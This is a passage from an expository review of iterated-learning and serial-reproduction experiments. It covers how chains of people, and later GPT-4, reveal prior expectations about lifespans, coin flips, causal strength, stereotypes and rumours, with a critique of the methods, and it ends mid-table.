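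| Topic | Bayes' rule with the real distribution | Two remembered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Length of poems | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Lifespans | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Running times of films | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Baking time of cakes | 7.0 | 10.9 |

For poems and lifespans, the few-memories model did slightly better on this measure. The pooled lifespan answers therefore do not settle the dispute on their own, and the evidence against the model for lifespans comes from the individual participants.

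The Bayesian figures come from a comparison that favours the theory. To allow for the small number of trials, Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated how an ideal learner would have responded to the same values that participants saw. But those values depended on the participants' own earlier answers. Someone who overestimates film takings will see higher figures, and the ideal learner will also predict higher totals from those figures. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people combine a value with sensible expectations in each round than that the chain ends on the true distribution. The final answers matched the real distributions less closely when Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the two directly. People misjudged the spread of film takings and reigns, and their answers for running times and cakes had a different distribution shape from the real one.

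Even so, the final answers differed widely between topics and often resembled the real distribution for each. Lewandowsky and colleagues considered this some of the most compelling evidence so far that chains reach people's prior expectations, since earlier tests had relied on how easily people learn something rather than on an objective distribution. They caution that nobody can observe the prior or the way people turn a posterior into an answer, and an error in one could offset an error in the other. The results therefore show only that people behave as if they had the right prior and drew from the posterior.

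### Word frequencies and coin flips

Reali and Griffiths studied a preference that single learners did not show. In their first experiment, 30 students saw six moving objects ten times each, and each time heard one of the object's two names. The students then named each object ten times, choosing between its two names. When they had heard the rarer name 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times, they used it on average 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times, respectively. Only six of the 30 used only one name for each object. Most researchers would conclude from these results that people reproduce the frequencies they hear.

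The second experiment used the same task with ten chains of five people. Each chain carried six objects, which gave 60 word pairs to follow. By the fourth generation, every object had only one name. Reali and Griffiths found that the prior that best explained these changes had an α/2 of 0.026, whereas a learner who considers all word frequencies equally likely would have an α/2 of 1. A model in which people draw from the posterior had a 41 per cent chance of predicting the exact number in the next person's answers, compared with 30 per cent for a model in which they give a single best estimate.

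Chains might make any material less varied, whatever people expect. To test this, Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains of five people with coin flips, which people should expect to split roughly evenly. The first person in each chain saw ten flips with nine heads and one tail or the reverse, which the experimenter arranged by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. Each person then predicted ten further flips, and the next person saw flips in the predicted proportion. In nine chains, the proportion moved towards one half. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, and later predictions were also extreme. The prior that best explained the results gave 95 per cent of the weight to a nearly fair coin and 5 per cent to a coin that might strongly favour one side.

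The coin chains show that the procedure does not always favour uniformity. The size of the preference for one word is less certain, because the 60 word pairs became regular faster than the model allows. An object's names are more mixed the higher the chance that two of its ten namings, picked at random, use different words. For learners who draw from the posterior, this chance falls by at most 18 per cent per generation on average, even if they expect one word to dominate completely. At that rate, at least 17 of the 60 pairs should still have been mixed in the fourth generation, and none were. People evidently drop the rarer word more readily than such learners would. One possible reason, mentioned by Reali and Griffiths, is that people favour the likelier hypotheses by raising the posterior to a power. The chain would then exaggerate the prior, as it does when the learner in the coffee example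 squares its posterior. The figure of 0.026 is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people expect a single name.

### Causes, rhythms and colours

Some expectations cannot be checked against a ranking of difficulty or a real distribution. Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, instead tested whether the measured prior could predict other judgments. Participants saw how often an effect occurred with and without a possible cause, and judged how strong the cause was. A program used each participant's answers to generate the data for that participant's next trial. The resulting prior was quite different from those earlier theories had proposed. In a second experiment, they collected ordinary causal judgments over a wide range of data, without a chain. A Bayesian model with the prior from the chains compared favourably with models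 that used the earlier priors. A third experiment found similar expectations in a variety of causal scenarios. This kind of check can be used for any subject, but it tests the prior and the Bayesian model together, so a good prediction does not show that both are right.

If chains measure expectations that people acquire from experience, groups with different experience should produce different results. Jacoby and McDermott (2017) tested this with serial reproduction in *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction*. A listener heard a short rhythm with random intervals and tapped it back, and the timing of the taps became the next rhythm for the same listener. After five rounds, the intervals of American participants clustered around simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2. American musicians and non-musicians gave similar results. The intervals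 of the Tsimane', an Amazonian people in Bolivia, also clustered around whole-number ratios, but in a different pattern.

Jacoby and McDermott found that the measured prior stayed much the same when participants reproduced the rhythms by a means other than tapping, and that it correctly predicted which rhythms listeners could tell apart. Both results make it less likely that the clusters come from hand movements. Differences in how accurately people perceive and reproduce rhythms could also produce a group difference in serial reproduction, but less accurate tapping would widen clusters or merge neighbouring ones, and is unlikely to create a cluster at a new ratio. Comparing the groups also required separate chains, because a mixed chain can settle on answers typical of neither group, as Navarro and colleagues' simulations show.

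*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* compares the systems of colour words that chains produce with those of real languages. Participants learn and pass on a system without using it to communicate, so words can't win out by being more useful. The chains still moved towards patterns common in real languages, so people's biases may explain why the colour words of unrelated languages are so alike. This is a weaker test of whether chains reach the prior than the comparison with lifespans, because participants already know the colour words of a real language and may be reproducing them.

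### Memory, habit, carelessness and short chains

*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* objects that chains in the curve experiment may end in rising lines either because people remember those lines better or because people guess a rising line when they have forgotten the examples. The end of the chain looks the same in both cases. Reali and Griffiths accept that limited memory may be the source of the preference for one word. They cite findings that children regularise inconsistent language more than adults do, and that adults regularise it more when the task is complex. Griffiths and Kalish's broad definition of a prior would include poor memory for irregular curves. The source of a preference makes no difference to predicting how knowledge changes as people pass it on, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know what people believe, because someone can find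 a curve hard to remember without thinking it improbable. The category experiment avoided the problem by keeping all the examples and candidates on the screen, and people still favoured simple rules.

Response habits are harder to rule out. A participant in the naming experiment may have thought that speakers used both words and still found it simpler to press the same key ten times. The coin flips do not rule this out, because people who predict a coin usually try to make the sequence look random. To keep participants' own naming habits out of the chain, an experimenter could ask them to estimate how often speakers use each word, and could then generate the next person's data from that estimate.

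To exclude inattentive participants, Griffiths and colleagues used a statistical procedure that compared each person's choices with those of the Bayesian model. They classified 48 of the 117 people in their first category experiment and 9 of the 73 in the second as responding at random, and left them out of the main analysis. The procedure therefore tended to keep the people who fitted the model. It also can't distinguish carelessness from a lack of expectations, because a learner who considers all 70 categories equally likely should choose evenly among the candidates that fit the examples, just as a careless participant does. A separate test of attention, such as trials with an obvious answer, would identify careless people without using their expectations.

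Tired participants might also drift towards whichever answers are easiest. Lewandowsky and colleagues reply that their participants worked on all eight topics at once and reached very different distributions, whereas fatigue should have pushed the topics in the same direction. In a chain between people, a single careless answer acts like a new seed, and its effect fades as the original seed's does, but frequent careless answers change the final distribution.

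Most of these chains ran for only five to 20 rounds, and the usual evidence that they had settled is that different seeds led to similar answers. For everyday quantities, the answers from different seeds no longer differed significantly after one to four trials. This is weak evidence on its own, because with only about seven participants per seed and a strict statistical threshold, the test could have missed sizeable differences. Lewandowsky and colleagues were more cautious when measuring the final distribution, using only the last ten of the 20 trials.

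A chain can also settle in one respect long before it does in another. In the naming experiment, each object had a single name within four generations. But with the prior Reali and Griffiths estimated, the initially more common word would take more than 130 generations to lose half its advantage. Five generations were enough to show that people prefer a single name, but if the participants had also preferred the sound of one word, chains of that length could easily have failed to show it.

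## Story and face chains with people

In the lifespan and category chains, a program generated the data for each round, so the experimenter knew how probable those data were under every possible answer. To study what people expect of men, women or strangers, psychologists have mostly used Bartlett's method instead, in which one person after another retells a story. Nobody knows how likely a teller with a given belief is to include a given detail, so researchers lack the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires and instead count which details survive.

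Researchers call it a content bias when some details survive better than others because of what they are about. Stubbersfield (2022) distinguishes biases towards behaviour that brings a greater payoff from biases with no obvious link to a payoff, such as those towards emotional material, threats and social interaction.

A detail survives a retelling only if the teller remembers it and decides to include it. Suppose tellers remember 90 per cent of all details, and include 80 per cent of the remembered details that fit a stereotype but only 60 per cent of those that contradict it. Each retelling then keeps 72 per cent of the fitting details and 54 per cent of the contradicting ones, and after four retellings about 27 and 9 per cent are left. Tellers who remember 80 per cent of the fitting details and 60 per cent of the contradicting ones, and include 90 per cent of whatever they remember, would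 produce the same figures.

A chain of this kind makes a small difference large enough to see. It shows which content survives, but not whether tellers remember that content better or choose to pass it on. Their choice may depend on what they believe, what they enjoy telling or what they think the listener wants to hear. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change the task, the audience or the material.

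### A story about a couple

Kashima (2000), in *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, tried to reconcile two findings. Individuals often recall details that contradict a stereotype better than details that fit it, yet classic chain studies suggested that the fitting details last longer. Kashima had chains of five people reproduce a story about a man and a woman whose behaviour partly fitted and partly contradicted gender stereotypes. Under some circumstances, people early in the chain reproduced more of the contradicting details, but towards the end the fitting details had survived better regardless of the circumstances.

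If each kind of detail had a fixed chance of surviving a retelling and nobody added anything, whichever kind survived better at first would survive better throughout. The order can reverse if people put back details they already expect. Suppose each teller keeps 80 per cent of the details that contradict expectations and never restores a lost one, but keeps 70 per cent of the details that fit expectations and restores 20 per cent of those that earlier tellers dropped.

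| Retelling | Contradicting details still in the story | Fitting details still in the story |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 70% |
| Second | 64% | 55% |
| Third | 51% | 48% |
| Fourth | 41% | 44% |
| Fifth | 33% | 42% |

With these numbers, the details that fit the stereotype level off at 40 per cent, while those that contradict it eventually disappear. Kashima gives a similar explanation, that groups tend to retain information their members share. Every teller knows the stereotype before reading the story, but a detail that contradicts it lasts only if each teller passes it on.

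### Memory or the wish to communicate

Lyons and Kashima (2001), in *The reproduction of culture*, argued that people favour stereotypical details when they communicate, so a story becomes more stereotypical as it passes from person to person. Memory alone could have the same effect. To separate the two, Lyons and Kashima (2006), in *Maintaining stereotypes in communication*, passed a story along 20 chains of four people and varied whether participants intended to communicate it. The bias towards stereotypical details appeared only when they did. This is the most direct evidence that communication is the main cause, but with only 20 chains divided between conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest bias in memory.

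Experiments with spoken conversation also point towards communication. Kashima, Lyons and Clark (2013), in *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives*, had people pass on two stories by talking. Details that contradicted the stereotype sometimes attracted more attention in the conversation, but people were no more likely to pass them on. *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* reports two studies with Chinese undergraduates, each with ten chains of four people who spoke face to face. One story was a research report about men of the Tchambuli, a people of Papua New Guinea, and the other was fiction about a football player. Participants favoured stereotypical details in both, so the bias occurs in spoken as well as written retellings.

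*Intergroup influences on the stereotype consistency bias* describes an experiment that varied which groups the teller, the person in the story and the audience belonged to. Only some combinations produced the bias. This suggests that the bias doesn't come simply from better memory for expected behaviour, because a memory effect should not depend so much on the social setting.

### Bad news, gossip and threats

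Content other than stereotypes might also survive retelling better. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) ran 92 chains of four people with a story that contained clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events. The negative events survived better than the positive ones, and participants increasingly gave the ambiguous events a negative meaning as the story moved along the chain.

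The change in the ambiguous events is better evidence of expectations than the survival of the negative ones, because tellers had to supply the negative meaning themselves. But later tellers also read a gloomier story, because positive events had dropped out. The misfortunes around an ambiguous event might have led them to interpret it as negative even if they had no special expectation of bad outcomes. Showing each ambiguous event to new readers in a neutral story would separate the two explanations.

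Other experiments suggest that the advantage of bad news has limits. Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004), in *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, gave chains of five people a story about their own group, and negative information quickly dropped out. Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, in *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 people and concluded that retellers preserve how positive or negative a story is. This counts against the idea that retelling makes every story negative, but it does not necessarily conflict with the results of Bebbington and colleagues, whose story contained both good and bad events, so that keeping one left less room for the other.

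People may not prefer to pass on bad news. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018) examined single decisions about what to pass on, without a chain. If people do not favor negative events when choosing what to tell, those events may last in chains because people remember them better. The paper also reports two studies in which people were more willing to tell emotional stories to friends than to strangers or acquaintances they disliked.

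In *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) ran chains of all men or all women and counted how many statements from the original text each person recalled. In the first experiment, people passed on more gossip about intense relationships between others, and did so more accurately, than information about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. However, the gossip might simply have made a more coherent story. The second experiment controlled for coherence and added ordinary social interactions. People passed these on as well as gossip, and both better than the non-social information.

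*Origins of sinister rumors* (Blaine and Boyer, 2018) reports three chain studies of how people pass on information about threats. Online participants relayed paragraph-long descriptions of hair dye, running shoes and acne medication, each with two sentences about a possible danger. They preferred to pass on the threats over other material, even when the text presented the danger as very unlikely. A general preference for negative or emotional content did not explain the result. In a fourth study, without a chain, participants chose which information to receive and again favoured threats.

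The result for unlikely threats is a reason not to read the end of a story chain as a prior. If people pass on a danger that the text calls very unlikely, its survival doesn't show that they think it probable. Blaine and Boyer attribute the preference for threat information to evolved systems for detecting threats and managing errors, because missing a real danger can do far more harm than heeding a false alarm. In five studies, Boyer and Parren's *Threat-related information suggests competence* asked participants which of two sources was more knowledgeable when only one mentioned a threat. The results suggest that mentioning danger makes a source look more competent, which could also give people a reason to repeat a warning they don't believe.

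Most of these experiments tested one or two kinds of content at a time. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds at once. It is one of five studies described here that researchers later repeated with ChatGPT. Each participant retold each story only once and no other participant heard the retelling, so the study was not a chain. A professional author wrote two creation stories of about 850 words each, modelled on five real ones. The 163 British and American participants heard one story in a prestigious accent and the other in a less prestigious one. After each story, they spent about five minutes on a different memory task, then retold the story aloud.

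The participants recalled 14.3 per cent of the statements. Events that break ordinary expectations about living things had the largest advantage, with odds of recall 7.6 times as high as for statements without this feature (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 14.6). Negative emotion came next, followed by social information and information about survival, which raised the odds 1.9 times. A prestigious accent raised them only 1.16 times. Positive emotion, moral rules and explanations of cause and effect had no reliable effect. All the measured factors together, including the participants' working memory, explained about 11 per cent of the variation in recall. Unexplained differences between people and between statements accounted for another 42 per cent.

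Biologically impossible events did well in a single retelling, whereas supernatural details disappeared from "The War of the Ghosts" in Bartlett's chains. These results may not conflict, because a single retelling corresponds to the first position in a chain, where the surprising details in Kashima's experiment sometimes had an advantage that they later lost. However, the real creation stories that served as models had already passed through many generations and still contained impossible events. A longer chain with the same two stories would show whether the advantage lasts.

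### Stereotypes of invented beings

Communication plays a large role in the story experiments, but stereotypes can also form when nobody is trying to communicate. In *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014) ran 24 chains of seven students with 27 drawings of aliens, one for each combination of three colours, three shapes and three ways of moving. At the start of each chain, they randomly assigned each alien six personality traits from a list of 48, such as "arrogant" or "tidy".

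Each student studied 13 of the aliens and their traits, then chose six traits from the list for each of the 27 aliens, including the 14 they had not seen. The next student studied 13 randomly selected aliens with the traits the previous student had chosen for them. The students thought they were taking a memory test and did not know that another student would learn from their answers.

The first students matched only 15 per cent of the traits in the previous set, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, while the seventh students matched 46 per cent. Part of the improvement came from a fall in the average number of different traits in use, from 39 to 22. Guessing at random among those 22 traits would match about 27 per cent. The rest of the improvement came from patterns that linked traits to the aliens' appearance. By the end of one chain, blue aliens were mostly sensible and successful,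 and green ones were vulgar. Students could therefore predict the traits of aliens they had not studied.

Martin and colleagues tested whether the patterns arose simply because the number of traits shrank, by comparing them with random assignments of the same number of traits. In all 24 chains, aliens that shared two features had more traits in common than chance would produce. The patterns did not preserve the original pairings, since after seven students 13 per cent of the original traits remained in place, no more than chance predicts.

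A stereotype at the end of one chain may thus be an accident that later learners amplified. The Aberdeen students shared a tendency to treat aliens with the same features as alike, and perhaps to notice colour first, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they had expected green aliens to be vulgar. Colour had the strongest link to traits in 17 of the 24 chains, compared with about eight if the three features had been equally likely to have the strongest link. Hutchison, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) found in *Context and Perceptual Salience Influence the Formation of Novel Stereotypes* that the stereotypes depend on the context and on how strongly a feature stands out. To identify a shared expectation about the traits themselves, a researcher would need many chains with different random starts that ended with the same trait attached to the same group.

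In *Many mickles make a muckle*, Dallimore, Smith and colleagues used chains to study remembered traits of men and women, about whom participants have expectations. The starting sets had no overall link between gender and stereotypical traits. Dallimore and colleagues report that after only four generations, the sets were full of traditional gender stereotypes. They did not preregister the studies, so readers can't check which analyses they had planned, but the result seriously challenges the view that memory contributes little.

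The result of the alien experiment may still be compatible with Lyons and Kashima's finding. People retelling a story can leave out details they have forgotten, but the students had to choose six traits for every alien, so they had to guess when they had forgotten. A guess about a man or woman is likely to follow a stereotype, so a task that requires an answer for every person can reveal expectations that a free retelling would hide. Lyons and Kashima could test this by repeating their experiment with a questionnaire about every detail of the story instead of a retelling.

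### Faces and trustworthiness

Uddenberg, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated learning reveals stereotypes of facial trustworthiness*, extended this approach by asking for numbers instead of traits or stories. People quickly form impressions of how trustworthy a face looks and agree about them, although there is little evidence that the impressions are accurate. The researchers adapted the experiment in which Kalish and colleagues taught people a relation between the lengths of two bars. They replaced the horizontal bar with one of 100 computer-generated faces, which ranged from very untrustworthy to very trustworthy in appearance. They replaced the vertical bar with the percentage of a dollar that this person had supposedly shared with a partner in an economic game.

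The procedure was the same as with the bars, with 30 training trials and 30 test trials, half of them on new faces. The first experiment had 40 chains of ten people, ten chains for each of four starting relations. Uddenberg and colleagues averaged the correlations between looks and sharing on a transformed scale. The averages below have been converted back to ordinary correlations.

| Starting relation | First three people | Last three people |
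|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy faces share more | about 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Curved | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| More trustworthy faces share less | −0.73 | −0.14 |

Uddenberg and colleagues concluded that people have a prior that trustworthy-looking people behave more generously. The chains with random starts support this best, because a clear relation appeared when there was none to learn. The chains that began with a negative relation are more ambiguous, because their correlation moved towards zero, which would also happen if people forgot what they had learned and had no expectation about the relation. Uddenberg and colleagues expected these chains to become positive eventually, but ten people per chain were too few to show it. The results still depended on the seed after ten generations, so the last answers do not yet measure the prior.

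The rules for excluding participants may have slowed the chains. Uddenberg and colleagues used answers from 400 people and excluded another 238 who failed checks of attention or data quality. One check removed anyone whose answers were much more or much less orderly than the examples they had studied. It catches careless people, but it would also remove someone who studied random pairs and answered with a perfect stereotype. The check did not depend on whether the relation was positive or negative, so it did not directly favour the expected result.

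A rising line might also have come from a habit of matching high values with high values, since most of Kalish and colleagues' chains produced one even though the bars had no meaning. Uddenberg and colleagues tested this with 60 new chains of ten people, all with random starts. In half of the chains, participants estimated how much money the person pictured had shared, and in the other half how much the person had kept. Habit would produce a positive correlation in both. Instead, the last three people in each chain had an average correlation of 0.39 for money shared and −0.43 for money kept, so participants evidently relied on what they expected of the faces.

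This design also rules out some of the other explanations that apply to story chains. Participants did not know that anyone would learn from their answers, so they had no listener to please, and they could not have remembered the correct figure for a new face. They may still have forgotten surprising pairings more easily than expected ones among the faces they had studied. Analyzing the new faces separately would reduce the effect of this forgetting, but participants' predictions would still depend on what they remembered of the lesson.

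The strength of the expectation is less certain than its direction. The 30 chains about how much money was shared and the ten chains with random starts in the first experiment used the same procedure, but their final correlations were 0.39 and 0.66, respectively. Individual chains varied widely in both experiments. The faces looked disproportionately white because the computer models behind them relied mainly on white faces, so the results may not apply equally to other groups.

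## Chains of numerical estimates through a language model

A language model can estimate a number in each round, as the people in the face experiment did. A program can then generate the next data from a likelihood that the experimenter has written down, as the proof requires. Zhu and Griffiths ran twelve chains through GPT-4, including the lifespan chain. Nine covered subjects on which psychologists had already run chains with people, and in the other three GPT-4 made forecasts. The results describe the April 2024 version of GPT-4, which was trained on text up to December 2023.

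### The procedure

Iterated in-context learning works as follows.

1. Choose a seed and use it to draw the first datum, such as a man's age.
2. Put the datum into a prompt with fixed wording and send it to the model at a temperature of 1.
3. Record the number in the reply as the hypothesis *h*.
4. Have a program draw a new datum from the likelihood P(*d* | *h*).
5. Return to step 2 with the new datum, until the model has answered twelve times.
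6. Run 100 such chains and keep the last answer from each.

Zhu and Griffiths wanted rapid, intuitive answers, so their prompts told GPT-4 to reply with only a number. This kept the model from reasoning in writing first. A chain that allowed such reasoning might converge to a different distribution.

The table lists the chains. The last column gives the round by which a statistical test no longer found a change in the answers.

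| Subject | Starting values | New datum | Settled by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes that produce an effect | Strengths of 0.3 or 0.7 | Two samples of 16 cases | 7 |
| Causes that prevent an effect | Strengths of 0.3 or 0.7 | Two samples of 16 cases | 8 |
| Coin flips | 30, 50 or 70% heads | Ten flips | 1 |
| Men's lifespans | Up to 150 years | Any age up to the prediction | 2 |
| Film takings | Up to $3,000 million | Any sum up to the prediction | 11 |
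| Length of poems | Up to 200 lines | Any line up to the prediction | 10 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | Up to 100 years | Any time up to the prediction | 8 |
| Running times of films | Up to 800 minutes | Any time up to the prediction | 5 |
| Baking time of cakes | Up to 120 minutes | Any time up to the prediction | 3 |
| Superhuman AI | Up to the year 2200 | Any year from 2024 to the prediction | 5 |
| Zero carbon emissions | Up to the year 2200 | Any year from 2024 to the prediction | 5 |
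| Mars colony | Up to the year 2200 | Any year from 2024 to the prediction | 9 |

### Judging causes

The causal chains follow Yeung and Griffiths's experiments with people. The prompt casts GPT-4 as a researcher studying whether a protein affects a gene. It gives the number of DNA fragments in which the gene was on, out of 16 without the protein and out of 16 with it. GPT-4 then estimates how many of 100 fragments without the protein would have the gene on, and how many of 100 fragments with the gene off would have it turned on by the protein. Dividing these estimates by 100 gives the strength of the background causes, *w*₀, and of the protein, *w*₁.

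To generate the next data, the program needs a rule for combining the two strengths. For a protein that turns the gene on, Zhu and Griffiths used a rule called noisy-OR, under which the gene stays off only if both the background and the protein fail to turn it on:

P(on | protein) = 1 − (1 − *w*₀)(1 − *w*₁).

With a background strength of 0.3 and a protein strength of 0.7, the gene is on in 30 per cent of fragments without the protein and in 79 per cent with it. For a protein that turns the gene off, they used noisy-AND-NOT. The gene is then on only if the background turns it on and the protein fails to stop it:

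P(on | protein) = *w*₀(1 − *w*₁).

The same strengths now give 9 per cent. The program draws the number of active genes in each new sample of 16 from these probabilities.

The final answers looked much like those of Yeung and Griffiths' participants, who expected a candidate cause to be strong but had no particular expectation about the background. GPT-4's answers also resembled people's in four other stories, about detectors for a special kind of pencil lead, side effects of allergy medicines, dogs that wag their tails to music, and psychics who try to make molecules emit light.

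Causal strength is the only subject on which Zhu and Griffiths tested whether the recovered prior predicts GPT-4's other answers. They asked GPT-4 for new causal judgments, without a chain, from samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and calculated what a Bayesian learner would answer under each of three priors. These were a uniform prior, in which all strengths are equally likely; the "sparse and strong" prior from earlier research on people, in which a cause is likely to be either very strong or nearly powerless; and the prior recovered from the chains. The error in the table is the typical distance between predicted and actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

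| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing an effect: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Producing an effect: error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Preventing an effect: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Preventing an effect: error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The prior from the chains did best on three of the four measures. The exception was the error for preventive causes, which was lower with the uniform prior. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior, but for causes that produce an effect, the prior from the chains predicts the answers barely better than the uniform prior does. The correlation for preventive causes is better evidence, because it is 0.07 higher with the prior from the chains. Since the error for those causes is also higher, this prior seems to predict which cases get high answers better than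 it predicts the answers themselves.

Part of the error may come from the test itself. The Bayesian predictions are averages of the posterior, while the chain method relies on the assumption that GPT-4 draws at random from it. If it does, single answers will scatter around the predictions even when the prior is exactly right. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers would reduce this scatter and make it easier to see which prior fits best.

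### Everyday quantities

Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's final answers for the six everyday quantities with those of the participants in Lewandowsky and colleagues' study. They made the comparison by eye because they had only graphs of the human results. The most common answers matched for all six quantities.

Distributions with the same peak can differ in spread, and Zhu and Griffiths report that GPT-4's answers often varied less than people's. GPT-4 may have firmer expectations, or it may give something close to its best estimate instead of a random draw, which would narrow the final distribution. The difference could also arise because the human graphs pool 35 people, who may have had different expectations, whereas all 100 GPT-4 chains came from one model. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4's spread with that of a single participant's later answers.

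GPT-4's estimates differed most clearly from people's on the reigns of pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had found that people overestimate these reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's estimates were more realistic, but the prompt described GPT-4 as "an expert at estimating how long Egyptian pharaohs ruled", while the participants answered as laypeople. A chain measures what the learner expects after reading the question, so the role may account for some of the difference. Running the chain again without the role would show how much.

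Zhu and Griffiths suggest that researchers could run chains through a model to get a first estimate of what people expect on a new subject. If the model's answers are more accurate than people's, as with the pharaohs, they won't show the errors people make, which a psychologist might want to find.

Zhu and Griffiths did not test whether these priors predict other answers. They reasoned that when the program draws ages evenly up to the predicted lifespan, the posterior depends only on the prior. A test is still needed, and this property makes it simple. A researcher could treat the 100 final lifespans as the prior, use Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4 should predict for a man of 18, 51 or 96, and compare the results with its actual predictions.

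A small repetition of the cake chain suggests that the results depend on the exact model. *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024), a blog post from the same month as the original study, used the same prompt with three OpenAI models. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo gave one peak at about 30 minutes, much like the original. GPT-4o favoured 30, 45 and 60 minutes, and 14 of its 100 chains failed to end in a whole number. GPT-3.5 produced no usable chains. Asking GPT-4o for the baking time directly, without saying how long the cake had been in the oven, gave a quite different distribution from the chain's, and asking 1,200 times instead of 100 made no difference. At least one of the two methods must therefore have failed to recover GPT-4o's prior.

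### When a chain counts as settled

Zhu and Griffiths used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another, to decide when a chain had settled. They took a non-significant result as a sign of convergence. But if the test compares two rounds of 100 chains each, and lifespans have a standard deviation of 16 years, it will miss a shift of about four and a half years roughly half the time.

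The test can also miss changes in the shape of the distribution. If answers near the middle spread out equally in both directions, neither set is higher overall. This probably explains why the test indicated that the coin-flip chains had settled in the first round, even though Zhu and Griffiths describe the answers as shifting gradually towards the two extremes.

The chains on film takings settled by round 11 of 12, so only one later round could confirm that the answers had stopped changing. Longer chains would have been easy to run, since a model does not tire. A stricter test would have started half of the chains from very low values and half from very high ones, then compared the averages, spreads and shapes of the two sets of final answers.

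### Ten coin flips

In the coin chains, the prompt gave the number of heads in ten flips, and GPT-4 predicted the number of heads in 100 flips of the same coin. The program then simulated ten flips of a coin whose probability of heads matched the prediction. By the twelfth round, most answers were close to 0 or 100 heads, so their distribution was U-shaped. If this distribution were GPT-4's prior, it would mean that GPT-4 expects almost every coin to land on the same side nearly every time.

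Zhu and Griffiths consider this a match with human priors. They compare it with how often phrases for different probabilities occur in a large collection of British texts, and with the chains in which Reali and Griffiths' participants chose between two names for an object. But Reali and Griffiths also ran ten chains with coin flips, and in nine of them people moved towards an even split. GPT-4, also working with coin flips, did the opposite. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it described the task as to "evaluate the bias in a coin", which suggests that the coin is biased.

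Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that involves no belief about coins, in which the model simply repeats the share of heads it has just seen. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The program then flips a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and might get 8 heads, in which case the model next predicts 80. The share moves up and down by chance until one set of ten flips is all heads or all tails. The model then predicts 100 or 0, and the chain stays there because every later flip lands on the same side.

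The speed of this drift follows from a short calculation. Let *h* be the predicted share of heads in one round and *h′* the share in the next. The product *h*(1 − *h*) measures how mixed the flips are. It is 0.25 for an even split and 0 at either extreme. If the model repeats what it sees, *h′* equals *h* on average and has a variance of *h*(1 − *h*)/10, the variance of the share of heads in ten flips. Therefore

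E[*h′*(1 − *h′*)] = *h* − *h*² − *h*(1 − *h*)/10 = 0.9 *h*(1 − *h*).

The product loses a tenth of its value in each round on average, so 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, is left after twelve rounds. By then, about six in ten of the chains that start from an even split are stuck at 0 or 100 heads. A histogram of the final answers would be U-shaped even though the model had no prior expectation about coins.

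A Bayesian learner with a particular prior would also repeat the share it observed. In Reali and Griffiths' formula, α describes the prior, and the learner's average estimate approaches the observed share as α approaches zero. A learner with α close to zero is almost sure that any coin always lands on the same side, but does not know which. Once it has seen both sides, the prior has almost no further influence and its estimate depends only on the observed share. A model that holds this extreme belief and gives its best estimate therefore produces practically the same answers as a model that copies the share.

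If a learner held the belief and drew its answers from the posterior, as the proof requires, those draws would add randomness beyond that of the flips, and the chain would reach the extremes sooner.

| Rounds | Share of *h*(1 − *h*) left if the model repeats | Share left if it draws from the posterior with α near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 73% | 55% |
| 6 | 53% | 30% |
| 12 | 28% | 9% |

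Sending the same prompt many times is a simpler way to tell these two apart. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a model that repeats the observed proportion will predict 70 every time, while one that draws from the posterior will give answers with a standard deviation of about 14.

To find out whether a model that answers 70 every time holds the extreme belief, an experimenter has to ask a different question, such as how likely it is that ten flips of a new coin will all land on the same side. A learner who expects coins to be completely one-sided should call this almost certain, whereas the probability for fair coins is 0.2 per cent. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that all the models it tested favoured heads when completing sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". This direct measurement cannot settle the matter, because the probability of heads on a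 single flip depends only on the average of the prior. A model that thinks all coins are fair would give heads a probability of 50 per cent, and so would one that thinks half of them always land heads and half always land tails.

Cui and Yu propose a different check, varying the chain's starting value. A chain that samples from a prior should settle on the same distribution from any start. If the model instead repeats what it sees, the average share of heads never changes, so a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 flips has a 30 per cent chance of getting stuck at all heads. They ran the coin chain from every starting number of heads from 0 to 10, at a temperature of 1, on six models from 2024.

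| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
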